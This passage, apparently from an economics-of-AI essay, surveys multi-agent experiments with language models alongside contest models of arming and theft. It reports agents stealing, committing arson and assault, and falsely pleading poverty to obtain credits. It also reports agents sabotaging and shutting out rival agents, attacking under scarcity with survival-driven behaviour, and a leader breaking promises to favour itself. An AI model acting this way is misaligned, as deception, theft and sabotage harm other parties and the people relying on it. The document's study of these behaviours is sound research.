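Recent prices give mixed evidence that compute is scarce. Rents for Nvidia's older H100 chips rose by nearly 60% in a year, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), although some analysts thought tighter credit might explain the rise. But the Chinese news agency 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) relays a report that long-term rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks. It attributes the fall partly to new US export controls, which left more chips for the American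 market, and partly to costlier finance and delays in building data centres. Elon Musk said the price of large clusters for training was still rising. If finished chips can't be used until buildings and power are ready, the scarce resource is a working data centre, which an agent can exploit only by gaining control of its machines.

Scarcity also affects what each party would steal. Suppose a party's output is its compute multiplied by the quality of its methods, and a stolen method would raise that quality from 1 to 2. The method would add 10 units of output for a party with 10 units of compute, but 1 for a party with 1 unit. A stolen unit of compute would add 1 unit of output for a party with the old method and 2 for a party with the new one. Parties with a lot of compute therefore have the most to gain from copying information, while those with good methods but little compute have more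 reason to take compute.

Abundant compute would make stolen processors less valuable and stolen methods more valuable, because every party could use a method more widely. Scarce compute has the opposite effect, but information still has some value to thieves. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts developers short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. Money would remain a rival prize in either case.

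## What language-model agents do when they can produce or take

The three views of AI agents differ on how much an agent or its owner could gain by taking, but they mostly share the assumption that the size of this gain determines whether the agent takes. Experiments on language models suggest that a model's training may affect its conduct more than payoffs do. If so, two groups of agents facing the same locks, courts and prizes could behave very differently because different companies trained their models.

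Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, distinguish two reasons why a language model might act as if something mattered to it. Its prompt may give it a goal, such as maximising points, or it may have picked up a tendency in training, either from the human writing it learns to predict or from later training that rewards the answers people prefer. Most experiments on cooperation between models put the goal in the prompt. *CoopEval*, for example, told its agents to maximise their own points. The results of such experiments unsurprisingly follow the payoffs, and they reveal little about how a model would act without a goal in its prompt.

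### Adding restraint to the model

Training can enter the two-party model as one more number. Let a be the amount of consumption an agent would give up to avoid using one unit of arms. The first party then chooses G1 to make

V1 = p1 × (2R − G1 − G2) − a × G1

as large as possible. For two identical parties, the gain from one more unit of arms equals the loss when

m/(4G) × 2(R − G) = 1/2 + a

and therefore

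G = mR/(m + 1 + 2a)

An agent with a = 0 behaves as in the basic model. Training that discourages theft would make a > 0, and an instruction to seek conflict could make a < 0. With R = 10, each side arms as follows.

| Restraint (a) | Arms, m = 0.5 | Arms, m = 1 | Arms, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 5 | 6.7 | 8 |
| 0 | 3.3 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 |

A restrained agent arms less than an unrestrained one at every level of decisiveness, but it still arms more when arms are more effective. If two models behave differently under the same rules, their training probably differs in some relevant way, but payoffs may still matter to both. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the payoffs while keeping the model the same.

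### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model and kept the rules the same. They ran five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

The agents' energy fell constantly, and an agent that ran out died. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agent deserved a grant. It could also steal all of another agent's credits, up to ten. The prompt described theft as illegal and risky, and the victim would know who had done it. Agents could vote to punish one another, but no court or police force punished thieves.

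| Model | Survivors in its own town | Crimes as a share of actions, own town | Crimes as a share of actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

All the Grok agents were dead within four days. The Gemini agents survived amid constant crime, while the GPT-5-mini agents died with little violence. Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but these figures come from one run of each. The researchers also used the companies' cheaper models, so the results may not apply to their leading ones.

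Hyland-Wood and colleagues later examined the Grok town's logs to build CoordX World, their own version of the town, and concluded that the deaths appeared to come from lack of energy, not from crime. Some agents died with credits they could have spent on recharging. This suggests that the town was not a case of anarchy breaking down, in which fighting leaves the contenders with too little to live on. These agents had failed to look after themselves, which the production-appropriation model doesn't allow for.

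Hyland-Wood and colleagues also found that criminals gained nothing of value from their crimes. This can't be true of every theft, since Akkil and colleagues confirmed that one Gemini agent stole five credits, which buy energy. But only 24 of the 237 crimes in the mixed town were thefts, and the rest were arson, assaults and threats. Agents read in their prompt that punching and intimidating others would raise their influence, but influence had no effect. Some agents may have believed the prompt and pursued a reward that didn't exist.

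### Models, roles and neighbours

Every town had the same ten roles. Anchor was told to create conflict, as in CoordX World, and another agent's role included taking what it could. These instructions can't explain why the towns differed, since all five had them. For example, the Grok agent working as risk researcher committed crimes in 3.6% of its actions, while the Claude agent with the same role committed none in its own town.

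But agents on the same model also differed from one another. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The third, Anchor, committed only three, although it was by far the worst offender in CoordX World, where it ran on a Grok model. Neither the model nor the role is enough to predict how an agent will behave.

Neighbours may also affect how often an agent commits crimes. The Grok agents' crime rate in the mixed town was about a tenth of the rate in their own town, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to the influence of more law-abiding neighbours. This comparison is imperfect because only three of the ten roles ran on Grok in the mixed town, and they may have been relatively peaceful ones. In the clearest case of influence, a neighbour's actions led to more crime, which suggests that a model trained not to steal may still do so in retaliation. A Claude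 agent committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in its own town. In the mixed town, after a Gemini agent had twice burned down its home, it threatened that agent once and robbed it twice. These were its only crimes in 4,122 actions there.

Honesty and theft also need separate measures. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 occasions on which one told another that it had run out of credits and needed a gift, when it still had some. That was more than in any other town:

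- 7 in the mixed town
- 4 in the Grok town
- 3 in the Gemini town

These totals count the same false plea sent to five agents as five attempts, so they overstate the number of separate attempts. The Grok town also had much less time to accumulate cases. Even so, counting only thefts would have missed the Claude agents' attempts to take credits by deception. Miller and Drexler expected deception to remain a problem even where theft was impossible.

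### Sabotage and truces

Anthropic's experiment with copies that had different instructions also changed the model while keeping the situation the same. Anthropic gave the three copies four hours and sorted the runs by how they ended:

- by force, when one agent shut the others out
- by passivity, when all but one gave up
- by truce, when all three agreed on a solution
- without a settlement

Every model tested began with sabotage, so the situation seems to have provoked conflict regardless of how the models were trained. How the conflict ended depended much more on the model, since only the newer ones usually made peace. Agents that made peace often undid what they had done to the others, apologised and asked a human to decide.

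Mythos 5 may have been trained to be more considerate, or it may just have understood the situation better. Anthropic suspects that it was important to consider the others' aims, which the older models often failed to do. An agent that cared only about finishing its own task could also prefer a truce to hours of sabotage in which nobody finished. More capable models are also better at fighting, and Anthropic warns that they can take forceful action more quickly.

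Agents may also gain unequally from a truce. In one contest that Mythos 5 agents held to settle the matter, the agent using the language Rust proposed an objective test that it expected Rust to win, though it worried about appearing to have picked the test for that reason. The contest was peaceful, but the agent still had a chance to influence the result by choosing the rules.

### Attack or do nothing

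*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a simpler game, with a different model and different incentives. In each period, agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and an attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was attacking while the other did nothing. Mutual peace ranked second, mutual attack third, and being attacked while doing nothing last.

Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models, 20 for each model in each version. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack.

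| Version | Claude Sonnet | GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 0% | 87% |
| Same, with public messages | 0% | 57% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 30% | 98% |
| Two agents, exactly ten periods | 100% | 100% |

The choice of model made a large difference when the agents didn't know how long the game would last, but none when they knew it would last exactly ten periods. Sonnet's restraint disappeared when the ending was known, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training simply outweighs payoffs. Theory predicts this result when the last round is known, and Gemini explicitly reasoned from period ten back to period one. An agent attacked in the first period in 60 of the 80 games with a known ending.

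The models may have recognised a textbook problem and given the textbook answer, rather than weighing what they would gain. The game also allows only an all-or-nothing choice, so a small change in an agent's inclinations could switch it from peace to attack. In the production-appropriation model, the same change might only move a little compute from production to arms.

### Taking control of the work

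Agents can also enrich themselves without stealing. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran 24 worlds with six agents each, using GPT and DeepSeek models. The agents could work, give energy to one another and vote, but they could not steal. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a little each time it called its model, and dropped out at zero. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only one agent at a time could access each puzzle.

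Rewards of 70 units were available each day, far more than the 18 units that six agents needed to stay in the game. But the agents solved few puzzles. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, they earned an average of about 79 units per world over all 25 days, little more than was available in one day.

Agents in all 12 worlds elected a leader. In half of the worlds, the leader decided who got the puzzles, and in the other half, a computer assigned them at random. Leaders who assigned the puzzles gave themselves more of the work. Inequality in energy rose by 0.15 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one agent has everything. But these worlds had on average 2.7 fewer days on which nobody got any work, and the longest time that any agent went without work fell by 1.5 days. The leader's position resembles that of the king in Boyce and Bruner's model,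 who brings order but can keep much of the gain.

Some agents traded access to work for votes. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won, and gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". In the economic model, a party takes output that somebody else has already produced. Here, a leader could take away an agent's opportunity to produce. The agent's owner might not recognise this as a loss, and a lock on the agent's account would not prevent it.

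Zhang and Shang also found that the consequences of running out of energy affected agents' generosity more than the wording of the prompt did. In four worlds, they removed the instruction to survive but kept the consequences. Agents close to running out received about as much help as in matching worlds with the instruction. In four other worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Agents there made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, though they competed even harder for control of the work.

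The response also depended on the model. Almost all of the fall in transfers came from the GPT worlds, because DeepSeek agents had made hardly any transfers to begin with. Most of the new promises of access to work came from DeepSeek agents. Each comparison had only two worlds per model, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but it suggests that training can affect which payoffs an agent responds to and how.

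### Farming, robbery and survival

Simulations with older language models came closer to the economic model in one respect, because each agent had to choose between producing and taking. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave nine GPT-3.5 agents some land and food. Each day an agent could farm, trade, donate or rob, so an agent that robbed gave up that day's harvest. When a victim resisted, the robber's chance of winning was a logistic function of the difference in strength, the form Hirshleifer proposed.

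But agents couldn't buy strength. Each received a fixed amount at the start, and the differences were small. A robber one standard deviation stronger than an average victim won 55% of the time. Agents could also resist without giving up any of the day's work, so they never had to choose between defending themselves and producing.

In all four runs with the standard settings, the agents first robbed one another and eventually all submitted to a single ruler. Dai and colleagues compare this with Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by accepting a sovereign. But the rules made that result likely, because an agent that gave in to a robber became the robber's permanent subordinate and brought its own subordinates along. Since groups could merge but not split, everyone would end up under one ruler if agents kept giving in from time to time. Hirshleifer also described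 hierarchy as one way for anarchy to end, but his contenders faced no rule against leaving.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents on a grid where they had to find energy. An agent used 2 units of energy for each step it moved and 1 for staying still, and it died when it ran out. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without telling them to survive. According to Anagnou and Salge, the strongest models attacked others under extreme scarcity, at rates above 80% in some cases. When a task required crossing a deadly area, GPT-4o and several other models carried it out only 33% of the time.

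Anagnou and Salge suggest that the models learned to avoid death by training on human writing, where death is usually bad. If so, training made energy seem valuable, and the payoffs under scarcity made it worth fighting over. They consider this weaker evidence than experiments in which the prompt doesn't hint at what should matter. The agents knew that they would die without energy, and the models may have read about Sugarscape, the well-known simulation on which this one was based.

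### When owners choose the model

Even if training has a large effect, payoffs still matter because owners choose which model to run and what instructions to give it. Suppose that each of two owners can choose a restrained model, with a = 1, or an unrestrained one, with a = 0. Each has 10 units of compute, m = 1, and the owners care only about consumption. If one model of each kind meets, setting the gain from arms equal to the loss for each side gives

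G2 × (20 − G1 − G2) / (G1 + G2)^2 = G1/(G1 + G2) + 1

G1 × (20 − G1 − G2) / (G1 + G2)^2 = G2/(G1 + G2)

where the first side is the restrained one. The solution is G1 = 2.2 and G2 = 4.4, so the unrestrained model takes two-thirds of an output of 13.3.

| | Second owner chooses restraint | Second owner chooses no restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner chooses restraint** | 7.5 each | First 4.4, second 8.9 |
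| **First owner chooses no restraint** | First 8.9, second 4.4 | 5 each |

Each owner does better with an unrestrained model whatever the other chooses, although both would prefer that everyone used restrained ones. This applies Hendrycks's argument about companies with weaker rules to the choice of a model. The argument is weaker if courts make owners pay for thefts or if customers avoid aggressive agents. It also assumes that owners can choose an unrestrained model, but they may not be able to if every good model comes from a developer that trains against theft.

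*CoopEval* offers some evidence on the effect of owners' choices by simulating users who switch to the best-scoring models. This switching favoured models that defected when there were no added rules, but models that cooperated when contracts were enforceable. The effects of good training may therefore last longer where the rules also reward good conduct.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests the production-appropriation model directly.

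| Experiment | How agents could produce or earn | How they could take | Could they buy more arms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues | Grants from other agents' votes | Theft | No |
| Anthropic | Only by finishing their own task | Shutting others out | Only by spending effort on sabotage |
| Chupilkin | No production | Attack | No |
| Zhang and Shang | Puzzles | Control over who worked | No |
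| Dai and colleagues | Farming | Robbery | No |

No published experiment appears to let language-model agents divide a budget among producing, attacking and defending while the researchers vary decisiveness or the attack advantage. Institutions such as courts and contracts have had more attention than the contest itself. Two studies each include part of such an experiment. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that humans beat language models at Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed budget among several contests but don't produce anything. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use up energy whenever they generate text, much as real agents use up compute, and regain it through jobs or donations, but they don't take it from one another by force.

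*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field needs simulations whose features researchers can adjust separately, so that they can trace a change in behaviour to its cause. In a small, direct test, two agents could each divide 10 units among the three uses, and a program would calculate the result. If payoffs affect how much agents arm, and attack and defence used the same arms, each model should arm more as m rises. If training affects how much they arm, some models should arm more than others at the same m.

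Researchers could also test θ by making arms specific to attack or defence. In the earlier deterrence game, an owner with property worth 100 should spend 25 on defence when θ is 0.25, and the thief should then stay away. They would need to run the test with and without an instruction to maximise consumption, since that instruction could hide the effects of training. They would also need to avoid presenting the test as a familiar economics problem, because a model that recognised the formula might calculate the expected answer but act differently when it had real property to gain or lose.
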